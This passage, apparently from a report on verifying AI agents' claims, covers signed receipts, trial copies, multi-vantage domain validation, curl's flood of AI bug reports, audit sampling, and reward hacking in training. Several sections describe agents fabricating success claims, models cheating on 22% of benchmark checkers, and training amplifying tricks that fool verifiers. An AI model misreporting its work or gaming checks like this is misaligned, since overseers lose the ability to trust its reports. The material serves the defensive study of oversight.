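Deletion is harder to confirm because the checker is looking for an absence. "File not found" may mean that the agent deleted the file, but also that the checker looked in the wrong folder or used an account that can't see it. A careful check therefore starts before the agent acts:

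1. The checker opens the file through its owner's account and notes where it is.
2. The agent deletes the file.
3. The checker looks again through the same account, in a new session, and opens a neighbouring file to confirm that the account still works.
4. If the claim covers the recycle bin and backups, the checker searches those too.

Lookups can establish that a file is gone from a particular folder, but no number of them can establish that no copy remains anywhere.

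### A record signed by the service

Sometimes the checker can't get into the affected account. The service that performed the action can then supply evidence by signing its response. *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*, an essay by a software developer, describes a small working version. The developer sent 78 agents to find and use a text-formatting tool on a company's website. With every successful response, the site returned the time and a signature:

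signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, response and timestamp)

HMAC-SHA256 combines a secret key with a message to produce a 256-bit code. Changing one character of the message produces an unrelated code, and nobody can feasibly work out the right code without the key. The key stayed on the server, where the agents couldn't reach it.

Suppose that a payment service uses this scheme and answers the airline's agent with "refund of $686 accepted, reference R-4471", a timestamp of 14:02 and a signature. The agent passes all three to a checker, who takes these steps:

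1. The checker sends them to a public verification address run by the service, which recomputes the signature with its key. If the agent invented the response or changed the amount, the signatures won't match.
2. The checker confirms that 14:02 falls within the agent's session. This excludes a genuine record of an earlier refund.
3. The checker confirms that nobody has submitted this signature before, so that one refund can't support two claims.

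All 53 successes that the developer recorded passed these checks. Most of the agents that failed admitted it, so the signatures caught fewer fabricated successes than the developer had expected. A signature also prevented a false rejection by confirming that one agent's success was real. That agent's log listed only one request, although the task needed at least two, and its model tended to garble the responses it copied.

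HMAC uses the same key to create and verify signatures, so anyone given the key could forge records. The checker must therefore rely on the service's verification address. With a public-key signature, the service signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, even if the service later goes offline.

Either kind of signature proves that the service gave this response at this time. It doesn't prove that the agent refunded the right passenger or the right amount, because the service would sign a mistaken refund too. It also doesn't prove that the refund still stands, since Monday's record remains valid even if the passenger's bank sends the money back on Thursday. The service needs a separate key for its test system, or a test refund could be mistaken for a real one.

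A signed receipt is weaker evidence if the agent's operator holds the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs a receipt for each call. The language model can't forge these receipts, and the system checks the model's statements against them. In a benchmark of 1,800 scripted scenarios, 1,200 of which contained planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of misstated counts. But whoever controls the software can sign anything, so the receipts don't protect against a dishonest operator.

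Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt for it. The agent presents an access token containing its owner's public encryption key. After acting, the service writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log designed to reveal any later alteration. The owner finds the receipt with a code derived from the token. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and verifying one about 0.28.

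The receipt contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the request, instead of the request itself. To confirm a claimed refund of $686, the owner calculates the hash of the claimed request and compares it with the one in the receipt. The scheme can't expose a service that colludes with the agent's operator, unless other services observed the same events. Someone who steals a service's key can put an old date on a new receipt, so Figuera uses the time the log recorded the receipt to decide whether to trust the key.

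The largest obstacle is adoption. Services have little reason to issue such receipts, and when Figuera wrote in May 2026, none did.

### Trying the action in a copy

A signature or a read-back comes too late to prevent a bad deletion. If the agent first performs the action in a copy of the system, somebody can inspect the result before anything irreversible happens:

1. The checker makes an isolated copy of the live system.
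2. The checker replaces its links to the outside world, such as the card network and the mail server, with stand-ins that record requests and send nothing.
3. The agent performs the action in the copy, and the checker lists what changed.
4. Once somebody approves the list, the live system performs the same action once.
5. The checker reads back the live result.

The last step is necessary because a successful trial shows only what would probably happen. The stand-in may accept a card that the real network declines, and the live system may change after the trial. An instruction to delete every file older than 90 days might match 400 files in the copy and 403 the next morning, so approving a list of 400 named files is safer than approving the general instruction.

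To list the changes in step 3, the checker compares the system's state before and after. Suppose that the agent must cancel one booking and refund it:

| Record | Before | Expected after | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to card | $0 | $686 | $686 |
| Booking | Active | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Loyalty points | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Passenger's other booking | Active | Active | Active |

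This work would pass a check that only reads back the card. Comparing the expected changes with the actual ones also reveals that the agent wiped out the passenger's loyalty points. In general, the checker looks for changes that should have happened but didn't (unfinished work) and changes that happened but shouldn't have (damage).

Somebody has to write down E before the agent starts, and E has to allow for harmless variation. On a live system, C also includes other people's work, so the comparison will flag a change such as a clerk moving the passenger to a new seat in the meantime. Nobody else works on an isolated copy, so almost every difference there comes from the agent.

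### Checking a web address from several networks

Web certificates rely on a read-back that is used to check millions of claims and that attackers have learned to defeat. A *certificate* lets a browser confirm that it has an encrypted connection to the real operator of a web address, or *domain*. An organisation called a *certificate authority* issues the certificate after checking the applicant's claim to control the domain. Typically, the authority gives the applicant a random value to place on the site and then fetches it. Only somebody who controls the site should be able to put the value there.

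The weak point is the route to the site. Networks announce to their neighbours which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, and the neighbours generally accept these announcements. An attacker's network can falsely announce the site's addresses, receive the authority's request and return the random value. Researchers used this technique to obtain certificates for a target domain from five leading authorities, in one case within 35 seconds, according to *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020).

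In February 2022, criminals stole $2 million from users of the Korean cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap, as Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues explain in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million*. KLAYswap's users loaded a script from servers belonging to another company, Kakao. The attackers diverted traffic for those servers, obtained a certificate for Kakao's address from the certificate authority ZeroSSL, and served a script that redirected users' payments. Neither KLAYswap nor Kakao had misused the encryption.

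A false announcement often misleads only part of the internet, so a certificate authority can detect it by checking from several distant places. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, began doing this in 2020. It required the value to be visible from its main data centre and from at least two of three remote points, in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt.

In October 2022, after a second theft, Mozilla's Ben Wilson asked in *BGP hijacking protections* whether the industry's rules should address these attacks. Certificate authorities and browser makers set those rules through the CA/Browser Forum, which voted on a requirement in July 2024. Its *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites both thefts and research from Princeton University, and passed with no votes against.

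The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* has required certificate authorities to repeat their checks from at least four remote points since June 2026, and will require five from 15 December. In either case one remote point may disagree, so an attacker currently has to mislead the main point and three of the four remote ones. The points must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that agree must span at least two of the regions served by the internet's address registries. An authority may retry a failed check as often as it likes, but it can't count agreement from an earlier attempt. Otherwise an attacker could mislead one point at a time.

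In *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues simulated attacks on about a million of Let's Encrypt's customer domains. They measured *resilience*, the share of networks that could not obtain a false certificate for a domain by announcing the same block of addresses as its owner. The last column below gives the share that could.

| Checking arrangement | Median resilience | Networks that could succeed |
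|---|---|---|
| One point | 76% | 24% |
| Three remote points, one may disagree | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| Three remote points, none may disagree | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Five remote points, one may disagree | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Five remote points, none may disagree | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Let's Encrypt's arrangement thus roughly halved the number of networks that could attack a typical domain. The reduction wasn't larger partly because agreement between Oregon and Ohio was enough, so an attacker could ignore Frankfurt. The rule about regions now prevents this. Observers' independence also depends on their cloud providers, because one provider's data centres tend to connect to the same neighbouring networks. The two added points in the table did best with different providers.

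The figures are less reassuring against skilled attackers. Using several points raised resilience only from 39% to 69% against 13 networks with a history of such hijacks.

Requiring every vantage point to agree improves security but rejects more honest applicants. If each of three remote vantage points independently missed a genuine value 1% of the time, requiring all three to agree would reject about 3% of honest requests, while allowing one to disagree would reject about 0.03%. Real failures aren't independent, since a slow update can affect several vantage points at once. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues) reports a measured false rejection rate of around 1%, and a retry usually succeeded.

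More observers don't help if the deception reaches all of them. The second theft, in August 2022, targeted users of Celer, a service for moving cryptocurrency. Kacherginsky's *Celer Bridge incident analysis* reports that the site's address lay in an Amazon block of about two million addresses, and that the attacker announced a block of 256 inside it. Networks follow the more specific announcement, so such attacks usually spread across the whole internet. The new rule therefore probably would not have prevented this theft, one of the two cited in support of it. Monitoring for unexpected routes and newly issued certificates could have raised an alarm.

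### How the observation can mislead

The state can change between the action and the check. A refund can arrive and bounce back, and a synchronised folder can restore a deleted file. With both a signed record of what the service did and a read-back of the current state, a checker can tell whether the action happened and whether its result still holds. An attacker can also create the right state only while the check runs, as in the domain hijacks. The certificate rules generally require an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that its check was unreliable. That is too slow for an attack like the one on Celer, in which the first theft came about 12 minutes after the hijack began.

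**The observer sees an old copy.** Browsers, servers and the internet's address directory all keep temporary copies to save time. The certificate rules forbid one observation point from reusing another's results, because a single poisoned copy could then mislead them all. A fresh random value also helps. No older copy can contain it, so an out-of-date copy will cause a false rejection, which a retry can correct, rather than a false acceptance. Checks for deletion lack this protection, because an old copy may still show a deleted file or omit one that was restored a minute ago.

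Checking an action can reveal more than the check requires. A bank statement that confirms one refund also lists the passenger's other purchases. The airline could instead ask the bank only whether a $686 refund with this reference arrived, and rely on its answer. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that signed records can also retain sensitive content and identifiers that link one record to another, and calls for access controls and limits on how long operators keep the records. Figuera's encryption hides the content, but the public log still shows which service signed each receipt, and anyone who obtains the agent's token can find all the receipts linked to it.

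Comparing records can miss effects that occur outside them. The booking table would look the same if the agent had also emailed the passenger's passport number to a stranger, because reading data and sending it elsewhere leaves the original record unchanged. A log of outgoing traffic might reveal the email, but only if the checker had kept one. In a trial copy of the system, the stand-in for the mail server would record the message.

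### Claims with little to observe

An agent's claim that it changed nothing else covers every record it could have reached, but a comparison covers only the records somebody chose to include. Restricting the agent's permissions is often more effective, because an agent that can write to only one booking can't directly damage the others. A log with no receipts is weak evidence that the agent did nothing, since the agent may have used services that don't issue them. The log's operator can also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check.

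An agent's claim that it searched thoroughly is just as hard to confirm. When the developer in the website experiment moved the tool to an unusual address, all eight agents missed it, and five reported that the site had no such tool. An accurate log of their failed requests would have seemed to support those reports. Basu's system caught 91.3% of planted "nothing found" claims by comparing them with receipts showing that a tool had returned results. This method works when an agent ignores or misreports results, but not when it searches in the wrong place.

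A checker can plant items and count how many the agent finds, as Smyth and colleagues did with defects in files. Another option is a second, separate search. If one agent finds 20 contracts with a certain clause, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two agents found 23 different contracts between them, so they probably missed about two. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes the searches are independent, so if both agents overlook the same unusually worded contracts, the estimate will be too low.

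The result of an action doesn't show why the agent took it. Suppose an agent refuses a refund "because the fare is non-refundable". The same explanation may appear in its reasoning log, but the log is also a self-report. The checker can rerun the case in a copy of the system, changing only the fare to a refundable one. If the agent still refuses, the fare type didn't decide the outcome. If it now grants the refund, the fare type made a difference, though other unstated factors may have mattered too. Language models can answer differently from one run to the next, so each version needs several runs.

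"This report is well written" is a judgement, but a checker can test parts of it. The checker can open every link, which in Basu's tests caught 78.4% of invented web addresses. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it, so *Actions with Receipts* scores the integrity of a record separately from its support for a claim. For a set of instructions, the checker can ask people to follow them and count how many finish the task. An essay or a condolence letter has no such test. Readers can judge it without knowing who wrote it, but they may reasonably disagree.

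## What checking costs, how much to check, and training on the result

After a checker confirms a bug, someone still has to decide whether it matters and then fix it. For curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, this work has grown as bug reports have become more accurate.

Many of the security reports that curl received in 2025 were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by curl's lead developer, includes one that named a function that didn't exist and contained debugger output from a crash that never happened. Anyone who tried to reproduce the crash would have discovered that it was fake. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing real security flaws had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

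Curl stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026, and by spring the invented vulnerabilities had almost disappeared. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15% to 16%, with reports arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Reporters now often include a good proof of concept.

But the workload did not shrink. According to Stenberg's talk, the maintainers need hours or days to assess each report, and good reports take longer than bad ones, although the fix is usually quick. Suppose, for illustration, that an average report once took half an hour and now takes three hours. When one report in 25 was real, the maintainers would have spent 12.5 hours per vulnerability. At 16%, they would spend about 19. Many of the other reports now describe ordinary bugs, so the maintainers get more out of this time, but they still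 have to find it.

The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) reports that they used the month to review features, fill gaps in the documentation and take holidays. Since 26 October, they have asked reporters to post less serious flaws publicly so that more people can help assess them. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws, a risk the maintainers consider unavoidable.

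### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with proofs of concept, in one email from a free scanning service run by Anthropic. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that projects that sign up get findings no human has reviewed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers judged five to be low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

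Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. A checker that accepted all 45 would have a precision of 91% if it were checking for real problems and 11% if it were checking for vulnerabilities.

Part of the gap comes from curl raising its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg also says that AI models often find strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and rerunning them doesn't show how unlikely they are.

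One remedy is to do more of this work before the maintainers see a report. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers spent about two days on each project, confirming the remaining problems by hand and working out fixes. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

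This is a better result than most unsolicited reports achieve, but it mainly moved the work from volunteers to paid staff. The backlog at Anthropic suggests how hard it would be to do the same for everyone. On 2 November, the public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for the flaws that its models had found in open-source software:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
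| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to validate findings is the bottleneck. At their pace of 99 reports in about 12 days, the MDASH researchers would need roughly two and a half years of working days to prepare 5,087.

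The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. So the figure is evidence that the flaws are real, but not that they are new or worth fixing. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

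Garrity, a persistent critic of the project who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference from 629 to the definitions: 217 findings have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 have received a patch since Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also complains, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. But more than 60% of the ledger's entries were added in those two months, so many maintainers had probably had little time to respond.

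Replay still saves a lot of work when most findings are false. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers spend half an hour reviewing each one would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. AnyPoC costs about $5 per report, so replaying all the findings would cost around $18,000 and pay for itself if it correctly removed at least one in seven. It would not reduce the time needed to judge and fix the remaining findings.

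### How often to check

When checking every claim takes too many resources, a checker can examine a random sample and penalise the false claims it finds. The sample has to be large enough that the expected penalty for lying exceeds the gain.

Suppose that an agent has failed at a task. It can admit this and gain nothing, or it can claim success. A false claim gains g if nobody exposes it and costs L if somebody does. The checker examines each claim with probability p, and a check exposes a false claim with probability d. The expected gain from a false claim is then

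(1 − pd)g − pdL

This is negative, so honesty pays, when

p > g / (d(g + L))

With g = 1, L = 9 and d = 0.8, the checker has to examine more than 12.5% of claims. The penalty makes a large difference:

| Penalty L | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 1 | More than 62.5% |
| 9 | More than 12.5% |
| 99 | More than 1.25% |

In the first row, an agent caught lying gets no reward but faces no other penalty. Since one in five false claims passes the check, lying still earns more reward on average than admitting failure, even if the checker examines every claim.

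The idea comes from economics. In 1968, Gary Becker modelled crime as a choice that depends on the chance and severity of punishment, and argued that heavier fines can substitute for costly enforcement. In 1979, Robert Townsend studied a lender who has to pay to verify how much money a borrower has made. In the simplest version, the lender should verify only when the borrower reports being unable to repay in full, because a dishonest borrower would profit from that report. By the same reasoning, an agent's claims of success need more checking than its admissions of failure.

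Heavy penalties are hard on honest claimants, however, because checkers make mistakes. If a check wrongly rejects a true claim with probability h, an honest claimant loses ph(g + L) on average. At the minimum value of p, this equals hg/d, which doesn't depend on the penalty, but a heavier penalty concentrates the losses on fewer claims. With h = 5% and d = 0.8, a penalty of 9 would hit one honest claim in 160, and a penalty of 99 would hit one in 1,600.

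The formula fits companies and people better than it fits agents. A language model doesn't keep the money it earns, and a fine after the session ends can't change what it did. The company that runs the agent can respond to penalties by choosing a more honest model, but the model may make false claims at the same rate as before. At p = 12.5% and d = 0.8, the checker would then expose only 10% of the false claims and accept the rest.

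If an agent ignores penalties, a simpler comparison is more useful. Let q be the share of claims that are false, H the harm from accepting a false one, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

c < qdH

At least 11% of the success claims by Advani's airline agents were false. If each undetected failure costs the airline $50 in complaints and extra work, a check that catches 80% of them saves an average of 0.11 × 0.8 × $50 = $4.40 per claim. The airline should look up every refund if a lookup costs less than $4.40. This assumes that the harm is about the same for every claim. If some claims involve much larger sums, the airline should check those first.

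Neither calculation is a good guide when the harm is irreversible. The check then has to come before the action, for instance in a trial copy of the system.

Random checks are still a good way to measure how often an agent is wrong. Suppose an operator checks 250 of 2,000 claims and finds 20 false ones, or 8%. If the check catches 80% of false claims, the true rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. The agent must not be able to predict which claims the operator will check, or it could be careful only with those.

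### What happens when a model trains on the verdict

Penalties can change a model's behaviour during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A replay verdict is easy to use as the score, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. But the algorithm reinforces whatever passes, including false claims that the checker accepts.

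This can quickly ruin a good checker. Suppose a model works honestly in 99% of its attempts and succeeds in 20% of those. In the other 1%, it uses a trick that always fools the checker. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its pass rate, then scales the two to add up to 100%. Because the trick passes five times as often as honest work, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows fivefold every round.

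| Training rounds | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really succeed | Checker's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% | 3% |

Someone watching only the pass rate would think training was going well. The checker is the same, but training has changed what the model submits. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect without training, when feedback from a browser check led their agent to find shortcuts and precision fell from 45% to 9%.

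In practice, training also improves honest work, which reduces the trick's advantage. But making the trick rarer at the start helps little. If the model initially used it in 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the collapse in the table would come only about a round and a half later. To prevent the collapse, the checker has to pass the trick less often than it passes honest work.

Scoring every failure as 0 is the same as setting L = 0 in the formula. The developer can subtract points for exposed false claims, or give some points for admitting failure. If an admission earns a, honesty pays when

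p > (g − a) / (d(g + L))

With g = 1, d = 0.8, no penalty and a = 0.3, the developer would need to check more than 87.5% of claims, which is possible. But the model would have less incentive to try, because giving up at once earns 0.3 and succeeding adds only 0.7 instead of 1. If training also penalises long attempts, the model may learn to give up on hard tasks. A penalty for false claims avoids this problem, but it teaches the model to avoid only the false claims that the checker can expose.

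### Hardening the checker

Checkers for agent tasks contain many errors. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the checkers' code but still found a way to cheat on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found a way to cheat on 47 of 89 tasks.

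Zeng and colleagues then built an automatic way to repair such checkers. It first moves the checker to a separate sandbox and copies over only the files the task asks for, so the agent can't alter the checker directly. Two agents then take turns. An attacker, which can read the checker's code, tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the checker to block that attack, and the attacker tries again.

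A fixer could block every attack by rejecting everything, so each change has to pass three tests:

1. A reviewer confirms that the change hasn't weakened the checker or altered what the task requires.
2. The new checker accepts a collection of solutions already known to be legitimate.
3. A fresh agent solves the task from the original instructions, without seeing the checker or a solution.

For 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, to do the hardening. Three stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows success rates per attempt, before and after hardening:

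| Model | Attacks without the checker's code | Attacks with the checker's code | Ordinary attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Hardening blocked most attacks by models that couldn't see the checker, with almost no harm to ordinary attempts. It was much less effective against models that could read the checker's code, so a developer who relies on it has to keep that code secret. This may be difficult, since METR reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had looked for information about how it was scored.

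Moving the checker to a separate sandbox by itself reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% when Opus couldn't see the checker's code. When Opus could read the code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%, because an agent that knows exactly what the checker looks for can put misleading content in the files it is allowed to submit.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair also worked better than a single repair. When the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and revised the code once, Opus's attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time with the code visible, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds. Dropping the three tests lowered the 83.3% to 72.5%, but it also caused more legitimate solutions to fail, reducing the pass rate of ordinary attempts from 93.8% to 83.0%.

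Across all the benchmarks, Opus could originally cheat on 295 tasks without seeing the checker. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%). But three failures are weak evidence about any one task. The zero-failures bound for n = 3 is 63%, so an attack that works more than half the time could have gone unnoticed.

Training would be a harder test than these attacks because a model would get many more attempts and would learn from each success. To detect a trick that survives hardening, a developer can keep a second, different checker whose verdicts never affect training. If the pass rate rises on the first checker but not on the second, the model has probably learned to exploit an error in the first. In the earlier example, an accurate second checker would reveal the problem after two rounds, when 36% of attempts pass the first checker but only 16% succeed. The second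 checker would stop being a reliable warning if the developer also trained on its verdicts.
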